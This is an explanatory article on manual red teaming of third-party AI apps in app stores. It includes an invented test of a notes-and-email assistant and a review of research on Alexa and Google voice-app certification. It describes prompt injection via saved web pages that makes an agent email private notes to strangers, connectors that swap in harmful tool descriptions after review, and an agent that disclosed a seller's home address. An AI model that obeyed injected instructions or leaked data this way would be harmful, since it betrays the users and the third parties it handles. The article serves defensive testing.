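# Manual Red Teaming as a Platform Defence for Third-Party AI Applications

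## Stores for AI applications and the checks they make before listing

In manual red teaming, people try to make software misbehave, adapting each attempt to what they have just seen. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it on their own models. Several of these companies also run stores or directories where outside developers offer applications that work with the models. A store's operator decides what to list there. Manual red teaming is one of the checks the operator can make during pre-listing review, the stage between a developer's submission and the app's public appearance.

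*LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) defines an LLM app store as a central platform that hosts, curates and distributes apps built on language models. The paper contrasts these apps, which depend on the provider's models and data centres, with phone apps, which mostly run on the user's own device. The store operator therefore often supplies the model, while a third-party developer supplies the rest of the app.

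### What developers submit

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024), in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, divide an app into metadata, knowledge files and an optional link to an outside service. The metadata includes the name, author and description that users see. It also includes instructions for how the model should behave, which Hou and colleagues compare to source code. Knowledge files are documents the model can draw on for its answers. A link to an outside service comes with a privacy policy and a technical description of the data the service collects.

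That definition fits custom chatbots best. A furniture retailer, for instance, can build a shop assistant by writing instructions and attaching its product information, without programming. OpenAI's custom chatbots, called GPTs, made this form popular, but the company now plans to retire them in favour of plugins. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, the standard retirement date for affected business customers is 11 December 2026.

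A connector gives an assistant tools for tasks such as searching a calendar or sending a message. The usual standard for connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification that Anthropic released in late 2024 and announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The developer sets up an MCP server, and the assistant passes the server's descriptions of its tools to the model. When the model selects a tool, the assistant sends the request to the server and returns the reply to the model.

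A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an assistant loads when a task needs it. Anthropic explains that Claude starts a conversation with only each skill's name and one-line description. It reads the instructions when a request matches the skill, and opens further files only if the instructions refer to them. A reviewer who tries only a few requests may therefore never trigger the part of a skill that could cause harm.

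The word "plugin" is confusing because OpenAI used it in 2023 for an earlier product. In 2026 it means a package. Under OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, the package can include skills, an MCP server or both. Anthropic's plugins can also include commands and agents, and Anthropic warns that some components run code on users' computers.

The form of an app determines how much of it the operator can read. The operator can read all of a skill, and all of a custom chatbot's instructions and files. For a connector, the operator may see little more than the names and descriptions of the tools and whatever the server returns on the day of the test.

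### Why these apps are hard to review

Ordinary software has a finite set of buttons and fields, and a patient reviewer can try most of them. An app built on a language model accepts any text over any number of turns, and its files and tools bring in more. Some of that text may contain a prompt injection, which is text from a user, document or tool that makes the model follow instructions it should not. Reviewers cannot list every possible input, so every test is a sample. Its coverage, the share of the app's possible behaviour that testing has examined, stays small however long the test lasts.

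The same input can also produce different outputs, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. Another model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18 to 28% of the requests got answers with different labels. With the temperature at zero, the figure was still 5 to 12%, though some of that came from inconsistent labelling. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages probably do not carry over to the much larger models behind the main stores, but the need to repeat tests still applies.

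A tester may need many attempts to find an intermittent leak. If an app leaks data in a fraction *p* of attempts, each independent of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all look clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the app leaks one time in twenty, a single attempt misses the leak 95% of the time and twenty attempts miss it 36% of the time. A tester needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and an attacker who fails can try again.

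Connectors pose a further problem because their code may run on the developer's machines, where the operator cannot see it. Anthropic tells users of its connector directory that the developer controls a connector's tools and can change them after review. OpenAI presents the same freedom as an advantage of building a server. Published code helps only partly. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) surveyed the full public MCP registry, an open list to which anyone can add a server, and could obtain source code for 14,353 of its 21,643 servers. Even when the code is published, nothing guarantees that a remote server runs it.

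A store approves an app as it exists at the time of review, but the underlying model can later change without any action by the developer. When OpenAI withdrew several models from ChatGPT in early 2026, custom chatbots that used them moved automatically to the closest newer model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Test results from before the switch were therefore for a different combination of app and model.

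Developers also change their apps often. Of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers while their meaning or destination changed. Much of this was rewritten description text, which may be harmless, but 370 servers had pointed an existing name at a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

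The registry keeps no record of tool definitions, so the census could not track changes in what the tools do, but two other studies did. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a smaller, more direct experiment that sent identical requests to 59 tools a day apart. Four tools' answers differed by more than their normal variation. Later, reinstalling some servers at exactly the recorded version numbers changed the behaviour of three more tools, so fixing the version number, the usual remedy in software, evidently does not always keep behaviour the same.

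### Three threats

A malicious developer builds an app to harm its users, for instance by stealing their data or misusing the accounts they connect. The developer knows a review is coming and can prepare for it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that passes its security review with harmless tool descriptions and then replaces them with harmful ones. Neither human nor automated testing before listing can find what the developer adds later.

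A careless developer means well but leaves a flaw that someone else can exploit. The app might disclose confidential files to a persistent questioner, or its server might answer callers who have not logged in. In Kraishan's registry census, such flaws were far more common than visible malice. An automated scanner flagged servers open to the network without authentication in 9.57% of cases, or about 6.8% after correcting for false positives (harmless items that a check marks as violations). The scanner found no hidden instructions to the model in any tool description, but it would have missed disguised ones. The registry also does little vetting, so a curated directory may have a different mix of carelessness and malice.

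The remaining threat is an app whose users want the forbidden output. Developer and user are then on the same side, and the rule they break is the operator's. Hou and colleagues mention a chatbot that disappeared from OpenAI's store for giving medical advice, which the company's usage policies forbade. On FlowGPT, another store, they found an app with a bland description whose instructions told it to accept dangerous requests, including requests for malicious software. Nobody in such a conversation has much reason to complain. (Hou and colleagues sort apps differently, by abusive potential, malicious intent and exploitable vulnerabilities, so their counts do not map directly onto these threats.)

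To find a flaw left by a careless developer, a human tester acts as an outside attacker. To check for forbidden output, the tester may only need to pose as a customer and ask for it. To catch a malicious developer, the tester acts as the victim and works out where the data went, which is hard when the suspected developer owns the server.

### The possible checks

Identity and paperwork checks establish who the developer is and whether the documents are in order. OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation requires a verified person or organisation behind each submission, a published privacy policy and a support contact. These checks give the operator someone to hold responsible and deter people who need to stay anonymous, but they don't test how the app behaves.

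A functional test checks that an app does what its listing says, without trying to make it misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, developers whose plugins connect to a server must supply five test cases that should work and three in which the plugin should not act. The three negative cases only slightly resemble red teaming, because the developer writes them in advance and they can be very mild. In OpenAI's example, someone asks a note-taking plugin to transfer $100. An app could pass all eight tests and still reveal its data in response to another prompt. Anthropic's reviewers run a functional test of each tool before a connector gets the "Verified" label, which Anthropic says "isn't a security audit".

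The phrase "manual review" means only that a person took part. That person may have read a privacy policy, tried the advertised features or attacked the app.

Automated screening covers machine checks of submissions, such as scans of text and code, classifiers and scripted conversations. It is cheap enough to repeat, and OpenAI scans the servers of published plugins every day. Its accuracy depends heavily on the type of problem. Kraishan checked 294 of the census scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them correct. The figure was 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version, which a scanner can recognise from a single line of text, but 17% for command injection, where the danger depends on what the program later does with its input. A store that relied on such a scanner would have to either pay people to check its findings or reject many harmless apps. Code scanners also can't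 be used when the developer doesn't share the code.

Automated red teaming tests behaviour by using software, often another language model, to generate adversarial inputs and send them in large numbers. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a response breaks a written policy, usually scores the replies. The method can repeat tests often enough to account for random outputs, but its results depend on the judge. When Larsen had two judges label responses from the same model, 32% of requests had inconsistent labels under one judge and 27.3% under the other. An automated attacker can also miss problems it was not instructed to look for.

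In manual red teaming, a person takes the attacker's role. People can read an app's stated purpose, guess what its developer forgot, follow up an odd reply and recognise a harm that no written policy describes. The method is therefore best suited to flaws that depend on the particular app, such as what its files contain or what its tools can do in combination. It is limited by testers' time and attention. A person makes far fewer attempts than a machine, and two testers may find different things.

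Like manual red teaming, penetration testing involves people attacking an application, but it usually targets the conventional software around the model (servers, logins, permissions and stored data). It works very well for finding a server that a careless developer has left open. Whether it also covers conversations with the model depends on the contract, so an app can pass a rigorous penetration test and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

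User reports reflect real use that reviewers cannot reproduce, but they arrive only after listing, and only when users notice a harm and object to it. A silent data leak produces few reports, and an app that gives users the prohibited output they want may produce none. Security researchers can find some of the problems that users don't report. Anthropic's directory terms require developers to keep a channel open for vulnerability reports. The terms also allow, but do not require, Anthropic to test listed software at any time.

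### Where human effort might pay

The largest stores cannot red team every app by hand. Hou and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT Store at more than three million apps in 2024. Testing each one for an hour would take about 1,500 people a year, at 2,000 working hours each. Updates multiply the work: the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census had produced 72,606 versions in about a year. Refusing to list an app also doesn't remove it from circulation. Anthropic lets users add an unlisted connector if they have its address, so a directory listing mainly affects how easily people find a connector and what label it carries.

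An operator that wants human red teamers therefore has to ration them. It could reserve them for apps that handle money or private data, or for those that automated screening has flagged. It could wait and test apps once they become popular, or test a random sample to learn what the cheaper checks miss. It could also have them test the shared platform, where one fix may protect every app. A store mainly has to decide where in this sequence human red teaming would find enough problems missed by other checks to justify the expense.

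## How a manual red team tests one application

A single case makes it easier to judge what human red teaming finds and what it costs. Suppose a developer submits an assistant to an app store, and the assistant can search a user's notes and send email from the user's account. The app, developer, store and results below are invented, but the method follows guidance from three organisations that test AI applications or advise others on testing them.

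The most detailed guidance is IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Version 1.0 came out in January and covers apps such as chatbots. In October IMDA added a companion kit for agents, software that acts on a user's behalf. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists its four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and continued monitoring and retesting. The notes assistant sends email, so both kits apply to it.

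Microsoft's guidance in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that the company's red team had run by October 2024. Google's guidance in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) comes from Mandiant, its security consultancy, and describes an attack on a banking chatbot that had not yet launched.

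These organisations use "red teaming" to mean slightly different things. IMDA uses the term for tests of what an app produces, including tests with harmless requests, and treats attacks on the surrounding software as a separate job. Mandiant's team attacked the surrounding software first. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the field in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found significant questions about what the term means. They warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A store's statement that it has red teamed an app therefore means little unless the store also explains what the testers tried.

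### Planning the test

The tester starts by reading the app's listing, its permissions and the store's policy. According to the listing, the app finds notes and emails them to people the user chooses, but its permissions let it read every note and send to any address without asking. Users can save web pages as notes, so text written by strangers will reach the model. The tester can see the names and descriptions of the app's tools (search, read, draft, send) but not the code on the developer's server.

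The red team next lists who could be harmed and how. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it, because tests planned this way are more likely to find problems that matter outside the lab. For the notes assistant, the most obvious victim is the user, whose private notes could end up with a stranger. People mentioned in the notes are also at risk, though they never installed anything. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

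That incident didn't require anyone to be malicious, so Microsoft's testers play ordinary users as well as attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that the same harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident. Someone testing the notes assistant plans for an outsider who wants the notes, a user who wants help with something forbidden, and a user who just wants to send an email.

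AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that tested 17 real applications. Deciding what to test was "a non-trivial exercise", and the participants rarely used off-the-shelf test sets, except to check content safety in apps for outside users.

The tester then turns each policy clause into something observable. Suppose the store's policy forbids apps to share personal data without the user's consent. That is too vague to test, so the tester writes down specific failures:

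- The app sends an email that the user did not request.
- The email goes to an address that the user did not name.
- The email contains private details from a note that the user did not ask to share.

A clause against harassment becomes a goal of getting the app to write a threatening message to a named person.

The tester also has to set the pass mark before testing because, according to IMDA, people otherwise change the standard once they have seen the results. IMDA recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harms, where even rare failures are unacceptable. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter still calls for investigation. For the notes assistant, the tester sets one hard gate: the app must never send private notes to an address the user has not approved.

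### Setting up the account

The tester creates a fictional user with about thirty notes, some of which contain a made-up salary, a medical appointment or a password. Each secret includes a unique string, so a text search will find it wherever it appears. IMDA calls these strings canary phrases and advises using them sparingly, because they can alter an app's behaviour. The tester also controls every mailbox in the experiment, including those of the "colleague" and the "stranger", so a successful attack doesn't reach a real person.

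Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly and a shutdown procedure that staff have tested beforehand. It concerns riskier work, mainly tests of AI agents' hacking abilities, but the precautions take little effort and suit any app that can act outside the conversation.

Planted data can also reveal a little about what happens on the developer's server. If one note contains an email address that appears nowhere else, and a message later arrives there, someone has read the note and used the address. The absence of a message proves very little, since a dishonest developer could copy the notes without emailing anyone in them.

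The tester must also decide whether to attack the server. A tester who stays in the chat window can miss serious flaws like those Mandiant found in the banking chatbot. Its team found an exposed interface that let them take control of the database server. They also altered the conversation history that the app sent back to its server. The model accepted the false history, which let the team make unauthorised changes to accounts. Daniels and Muneer conclude that developers must secure the entire application, not just the prompts. A store operator, however, doesn't own the server and would need the developer's permission to attack it. The tester in this example has no such permission and works only through the assistant, which leaves a large part of the app unexamined.

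### Running the tests

Of the 40 tests in the plan, the tester designs 30 in advance and leaves 10 open for following up anything odd. This gives some time to each of the two types of red teaming IMDA distinguishes, targeted, which covers risks named beforehand, and open-ended, which looks for risks nobody has thought of.

Ten of the planned tests are single prompts. The tester asks for something forbidden, first plainly and then with a pretext or a claim of authority. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internal workings, and sometimes better, so a tester without specialist mathematics can find many flaws. The tester also notes any run in which the app tries to comply but gets the details wrong. IMDA suggests counting these separately, because an app that gives the wrong address may give the right one next time.

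Six tests are long conversations that begin with harmless requests and move gradually towards the forbidden one. The tester records how many turns the app takes to fail, as a rough measure of the effort an attacker would need.

Ten tests cover untrusted content that arrives through a tool. The tester saves a web page containing instructions addressed to the assistant, then acts as an innocent user and asks for a summary of recent notes. The app passes if it treats the page as material to summarise and fails if it follows the instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a similar case, an email assistant that reads a scammer's message and then shows the user a malicious link.

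The app might return a good summary after sending an email the user never sees, so IMDA's October kit has testers examine the whole task rather than just the final answer. Chee reports that this includes checking which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. The tool calls go through the operator's assistant, so the operator should be able to record them even without access to the server.

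The last four planned tests are ordinary requests, such as emailing a meeting summary to a colleague. They can expose failures that happen without an attacker. They also check that the app still works, since an app that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

Because answers vary, the tester runs each test three times and restores the account before every run. Otherwise, an email sent in the first run, or something the app remembered, could influence the second. When time is short, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating only a targeted subset, such as the prompts that gave borderline results.

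### Logging and rating what happened

Microsoft's team describes each finding by the system under test, the actor whom the tester was playing, the techniques and steps, the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact. Naming the actor shows whether the failure needed an expert attacker or just an unlucky user. The steps let the developer reproduce the failure. An excerpt from the notes assistant's log might look like this, with the exact prompts kept in a restricted file:

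| Test | Actor and goal | Kind of test | Failures in three runs | Evidence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 04 | User wants the app's confidential settings | Single prompt | 0 | Transcripts | None found |
| 13 | User wants to threaten a former partner | Long conversation | 2: app drafted the message but did not send it | Transcripts, turns 9 and 11 | Medium |
| 22 | Outsider wants private notes | Untrusted content in a saved web page | 1: app emailed the planted salary to the outsider | Tool calls; message in test mailbox | Critical |
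| 27 | User wants to send a colleague a meeting summary | Ordinary request | 1: summary included a planted medical detail | Sent message | High |
| 34 | Same user, with two notes that mention the same person | Follow-up to test 27 | 3: medical detail included every time | Sent messages | High |

*Illustrative log for an invented app.*

After the odd result in test 27, the tester reread the notes, saw that the meeting and the medical appointment involved the same person, and guessed that the app was mixing up notes that shared a name. To check this, the tester added an unplanned test, test 34, which the app failed every time. The developer could then reproduce the intermittent fault and fix it.

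The tester rates severity by how bad the outcome is and how easily it could happen. IMDA's factors include whether the app affects people other than its users, whether it connects to other systems, and whether a person checks its output before anything happens. The failure in test 22 is serious on all three counts. The app failed in only one of three runs, but an outsider could put the same text on many web pages and wait. The tester rates test 13 lower because the user still has to send the message and could have written it without help.

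The app sent private notes to an unapproved address, which fails the hard gate, so the store withholds the listing however well the app did elsewhere. A percentage score would have hidden this. If the other tests were clean, the app failed seven of 120 runs, which would make it 94% safe. IMDA makes the same point about an app with 99% accuracy, because the remaining 1% of failures may be critical.

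The tester should also check whether a failure is real. The assistant may have sent the email because the tester set up the account wrongly, or the model may have invented a "leaked" detail. Planted strings help to distinguish a real leak from an invented one, since a model is very unlikely to produce one of these strings by chance.

### Retesting after the fix

The developer could respond to test 22 by adding a sentence to the app's instructions that tells the model to ignore commands in saved pages. That may reduce failures, but it is a weak fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model exposed to untrusted input may produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. A better fix puts the control outside the model. Ordinary code could, for example, block every email until the user has seen the recipient and the full text and pressed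 a button. The tester would then try to bypass this control, perhaps by checking whether part of a long message is hidden from the user.

IMDA recommends running the full test set again after any change to an app's instructions, because fixing one kind of failure can cause another. At three minutes a run, two hours allow 40 runs, enough to repeat every test once, or to run the four failed tests five times each and spot-check 20 others. The tester of the notes assistant would probably choose the second option, since test 22 failed only one time in three. But if the fix had changed nothing and the true failure rate were one in three, test 22 would still pass all five runs about 13% of the time.

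Microsoft's team repeats this process over several rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles. Its members report the risks, and the product teams work on the fixes. A store has less control because it can refuse to list the app but can't make the developer choose the stronger fix or keep it in place after approval.

### What twelve hours covers

| Stage | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
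| Planning | Reading, list of harms, test goals, account | 2 |
| Testing | 40 tests × 3 runs × 3 minutes | 6 |
| Writing up | Evidence, severity, decision | 2 |
| Retesting | 40 runs × 3 minutes | 2 |
| Total | | 12 |

*Illustrative budget, not a measurement.*

Three minutes is an average, since a single prompt may take one minute and a long conversation eight. The total covers one tester and one round of fixes. It leaves out attacks on the server, outside experts, a second opinion on severity, and time arguing with the developer. An app with twenty tools or several languages would need more time, and a chatbot with no tools would need less.

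Software could shorten the work. Microsoft built PyRIT, a free toolkit that rewrites prompts in many variations, runs multi-step attacks and scores the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with moving their team from fully manual testing to "red teaming supported by automation". In the notes example, a script could restore the account, replay the second and third runs and search the outgoing mail for planted strings. Those repeats take up four of the six testing hours, so the script might save a lot of time. It would save the least in long conversations, where the tester bases each message on the last answer and replayed messages would soon stop fitting the replies.

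Even with this help, the test is manual red teaming as long as a person decides what to try next and whether the result is a failure.

### What people add

People are good at judging context. "See you outside your office on Friday" is friendly when sent to a colleague but frightening when sent to a former partner who has asked for no contact. A tester who has read the notes knows which it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that LLM judges work well for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech. The judges were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and in several operations Microsoft's team had to bring in experts to assess the risk.

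Knowing how an app is used also helps testers design attacks. IMDA describes a test of CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious WhatsApp messages. The testing company Advai began with public collections of attacks, which gave it a quick first impression. It then added 386 human-written prompts, some of which imitated the doctored content and small variations that scammers use. Tests specific to the service were essential for finding weaknesses unique to it.

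The evidence on whether safeguards carry over from English to other languages is mixed. IMDA reports that when the testing company Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot, safeguards that held in English could fail in Chinese. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the English safety training of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, though they cautioned that less widely used languages needed further study. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Vulcan tested a complete application and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a family of models. A store still can't assume that an app that is safe in English is safe in the other languages its users speak.

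Human testers also notice harms that no attacker is seeking. In late 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an organisation that runs red-teaming exercises, brought together experts in culture and language from nine Asian countries to test models in their own languages. They found that cultural bias was not uncommon, both in everyday use and under attack. A tester looking only for security holes would probably have missed much of it.

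### Where people are weak

Two testers given the same twelve hours would not produce the same log. A second tester might have dismissed the medical detail in test 27 as chance and spent the remaining time on something else. Ratings also vary. IMDA notes that human raters may disagree on subjective topics, and it recommends simple scoring, such as harmful or not harmful, because people struggle to apply fine scales consistently. Planned tests and written criteria reduce the variation, but removing it entirely would also remove the freedom to improvise. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming methods, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

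Testers also get tired. IMDA lists decision fatigue as a risk when people have to check large volumes of an app's output, and a tester reading the last of 120 transcripts faces much the same risk. The failure in test 27 was one unwanted sentence in an otherwise correct email, which a tired reader could easily miss.

The work can also be distressing. The notes assistant's tester sees little worse than a threatening email, but someone who tests companion chatbots all week may see far more disturbing material. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, including red teamers and content moderators, found poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and heightened vigilance long after exposure. It also found that the more successful people were at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output.

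That guilt is less of a problem for moderators, who review what others have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) attributes a distinct set of mental health risks to the interactive side of red teaming, in which testers play roles and create disturbing content with the model. The size of the problem is uncertain. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), researchers had done little empirical work on the psychological effects of red teaming, and much of the concern rests on studies of comparable jobs.

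Suggested protections include warnings, breaks, monitoring of testers' mood and the right to refuse a topic. IMDA adds support networks and limits on exposure, and Microsoft's team wants testers to be able to stop when they need to. Automation may also help. One participant in the *AURA* study found it reassuring to use prompts from an existing data set, because someone else had thought of them.

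## Alexa and Google Assistant: certification tested from outside

The earliest large body of evidence on real reviews comes from voice assistants, before today's language models, and it shows reviews much shorter than the twelve-hour test of the notes assistant. By 2019 Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant both let outside developers publish voice apps, which people used by talking to a smart speaker. Google called these apps actions, and Amazon called them skills. Amazon's skills are unrelated to the instruction folders of the same name that AI agents load today.

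Amazon and Google published content and privacy rules, required every app to pass a certification review, and said they would reject or suspend apps that broke the rules. In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested the review process by submitting hundreds of apps built to break them.

The platform held a list of the phrases each app understood and the kinds of information the app could capture, such as a first name. The code that chose the app's replies usually ran on the developer's server, where reviewers could not read it, much as with a connector today. But most voice apps followed a script, which made them easier to test than apps built on language models. *SkillDetective* (Young, Liao and colleagues, 2022) counted an average of 24 possible responses per skill in 64 simple Alexa skills, and 40 in 100 skills chosen because they collected personal data,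 so a patient tester could have heard nearly all of a skill's responses.

### The submissions

Between April 2019 and July 2020, Cheng and colleagues submitted 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions, each of which broke one of 55 policies. Some carried advertising aimed at children, hate speech or false medical claims, and one travel skill asked for the user's passport number. The apps were very simple. Many gave a single response and ended, while others asked for personal information in their welcome message, so that a reviewer would see the violation without looking for it. Five security researchers confirmed that every app contained a violation.

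| Platform and category | Submitted | Eventually certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 (24%) |

*Results from Cheng and colleagues.*

Amazon certified 193 of the 234 skills at the first attempt. Nine of the 41 rejections concerned the user interface, so the review initially stopped at most 32 skills, or 14%, for breaking a policy. All 41 passed later, 38 of them on the second submission, because the review missed behaviour outside the range it tested. Google did better, never certifying 233 of the 381 actions even when the researchers resubmitted them in the same way.

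Google enforced some rules much more consistently than others. It rejected all 24 children's actions with content unsuitable for all ages and all 10 general actions that collected health information, but it certified 10 of 11 general actions that made false or misleading medical claims and 6 of 15 children's actions that contained advertisements. A reviewer can recognise a health question from one sentence but may have to look up a medical claim to know that it is false, which may explain some of the difference. However, the numbers are small, and Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

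### What the reviews seem to have involved

Neither company disclosed how its certification worked, so Cheng and colleagues inferred it from the verdicts, the feedback emails and the records on their own servers. They concluded that a review normally covered fewer than three voice responses. A reviewer would therefore normally miss most of the responses in a skill with 24 possible ones.

More testing time would not have fixed everything, however. Amazon certified several skills that broke a rule in their first response. One children's skill asked for the user's full name, which the rules forbade. The skill's database showed that a reviewer or a testing tool had entered full names during the review, but Amazon certified the skill anyway.

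Verdicts were also inconsistent. Amazon rejected a skill called "Surprising Art facts" under a rule against hate speech in any skill, then rejected it again under a narrower rule against hate speech in children's skills. It certified the third submission, which still contained the same material. Google rejected one action and certified an identical copy. The researchers also submitted 20 Alexa skills within ten minutes from a single developer account, each breaking a different policy, and Amazon certified all 20 the same day.

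Amazon seems to have relied heavily on what developers declared about themselves. On the submission form, developers stated whether a skill collected personal information, was aimed at children or contained advertising. Amazon rejected skills when developers admitted a violation, but usually certified violating skills when developers falsely denied it. The public descriptions of some test skills included a warning that they contained policy-violating content, and Amazon did not reject any of them for it.

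On both platforms, developers could change the code on their servers after approval without another review. After Amazon certified a children's skill that asked only for a first name, Cheng and colleagues changed it to ask for a full name and store the answer, and Amazon did not review it again.

It is unclear how much of the checking people did. Cheng and colleagues thought it was largely manual, mainly because the verdicts were inconsistent. Most of Amazon's feedback emails arrived between 11:40 pm and 8:37 am, US Eastern time, which suggested an outsourced team abroad, although an automated system could have sent them. Google returned about half of its 2020 decisions in less than an hour. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) cites a 2021 finding by Wang and colleagues that both companies also used automated tests, and that testing covered only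 a small subset of possible conversations.

The results therefore measure the combined performance of human reviewers and software, and the contribution of each is unknown. They are weak evidence about manual red teaming, because nothing in them suggests that anyone at either company tried to make the apps misbehave. Cheng and colleagues believed that reviewers opened each skill much as an ordinary user would and checked what they heard against the rules, which is closer to a functional test with a policy check than to red teaming.

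### How far the results reach

The researchers made so many of the violations obvious that Amazon's 100% approval rate is strong evidence that its review missed easy cases. The rate does not show how many real developers broke the rules or how reviewers would have handled more complicated apps. Cheng and colleagues mainly tested content rules and left out advanced features such as control of smart-home devices.

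Google's figures may also make its review look slightly more effective than it was. Google rejected some actions because they looked like unfinished tests, and those actions contained a spoken warning that they were tests. Those rejections don't show that anyone noticed the violations.

The researchers classed 29 of the 55 policies as high-risk because breaking them could involve malicious content or leak personal information. To protect users, their apps announced before any high-risk content that they contained policy-violating material for testing, and told the listener how to stop it. The university's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers sought a waiver of consent for the reviewers because telling them would have changed the result. Once an app passed certification, the researchers removed the violation and deleted any data they had collected. A few members of the public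 enabled the skills, but usage records indicated that none of them had been affected.

Amazon replied that it had added certification checks. Google fixed a vulnerability the researchers had reported, paid them a bounty, and said it would keep improving its processes and technology. In their replies, neither company said whether reviewers would test for longer.

Users expected more from the reviews than they provided. In a survey of 203 people in the United States by Cheng and colleagues, 71% of Alexa users and 90% of Google Assistant users said they definitely or probably trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than 90% of each group wanted the company to reject malicious apps before publication.

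### Violations already in the stores

Planted violations show what a review lets through. To see what real developers had published, Cheng and colleagues tested by hand 755 of the 3,401 children's skills in Amazon's store in July 2020. They typed requests into Amazon's simulator, recorded the replies and checked them with a simple keyword program. The program flagged 33 skills, two of which the researchers dismissed as false positives.

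Eighteen of the remaining 31 appeared to collect personal data from children, nine contained advertising or sent children to outside content, and four asked for five-star ratings. Another 34 skills were broken. A basic functional test should catch this, although some may have worked when Amazon approved them. On Google Assistant, the researchers tested all 114 children's actions and found one violation, an action that asked for the user's name. Google removed it after they reported it.

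The 31 violations amount to about 4% of the skills tested, but that isn't an estimate for the whole store, because the researchers picked skills that had a privacy policy, and so might collect data, or had poor ratings. They also did not measure how many violations the keyword program missed.

Young and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, then built SkillDetective, a tool that automates conversations with voice apps. It opens an app with a sample phrase from the app's listing, identifies what kind of question the app has asked, and chooses an answer. It then restarts the app to try the other possible answers. It can also transcribe recordings and read text in images, and it checks what it finds against 52 policies. They ran it on 54,055 Alexa skills and 5,583 Google actions, and identified 6,079 skills (11%) and 175 actions (3%) that potentially broke at least one policy.

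Most of these violations were in the listings. The descriptions of 3,452 Alexa skills included requests for positive ratings, which Amazon forbids, and 1,709 health skills lacked a required disclaimer about medical advice. A program could have found all of the listing violations by reading only the store's web pages. Conversations with the apps revealed 1,362 violations, some of them in children's skills that asked for a name or an age.

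Conversation also took most of the testing time. Young and colleagues report an average of about ten minutes per skill. For nearly 60,000 apps, that comes to almost 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The researchers could run many tests at once, and to save time they tested most apps in a faster mode that followed each conversation for at most seven steps.

Of the violations the tool found in conversation, 78% appeared within the first three exchanges. The seven-step limit probably inflates that share, since the tool rarely had a chance to find later violations. The tool also found 244 skills that broke a rule in their first reply, where anyone who opened the skill would have seen it. In each case, either certification missed the violation or the developer added it afterwards, and testing a live store cannot distinguish between the two.

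People still had to check the tool's results. A classifier called Perspective flagged 554 replies as highly toxic, but the researchers agreed on only 208 of them. The tool also missed two of the 11 policy-breaking skills that people found in a random sample of 100.

Young and colleagues separately tested SkillDetective on 61 skills that manual testing had shown to collect personal data. Working alone, it identified 50. When they gave its detector the replies from the human-led conversations, it identified 54. On this small set, seven of the 11 misses seem to have occurred because the detector did not recognise a violation in the text, and only about four because SkillDetective did not reach the violation in conversation.

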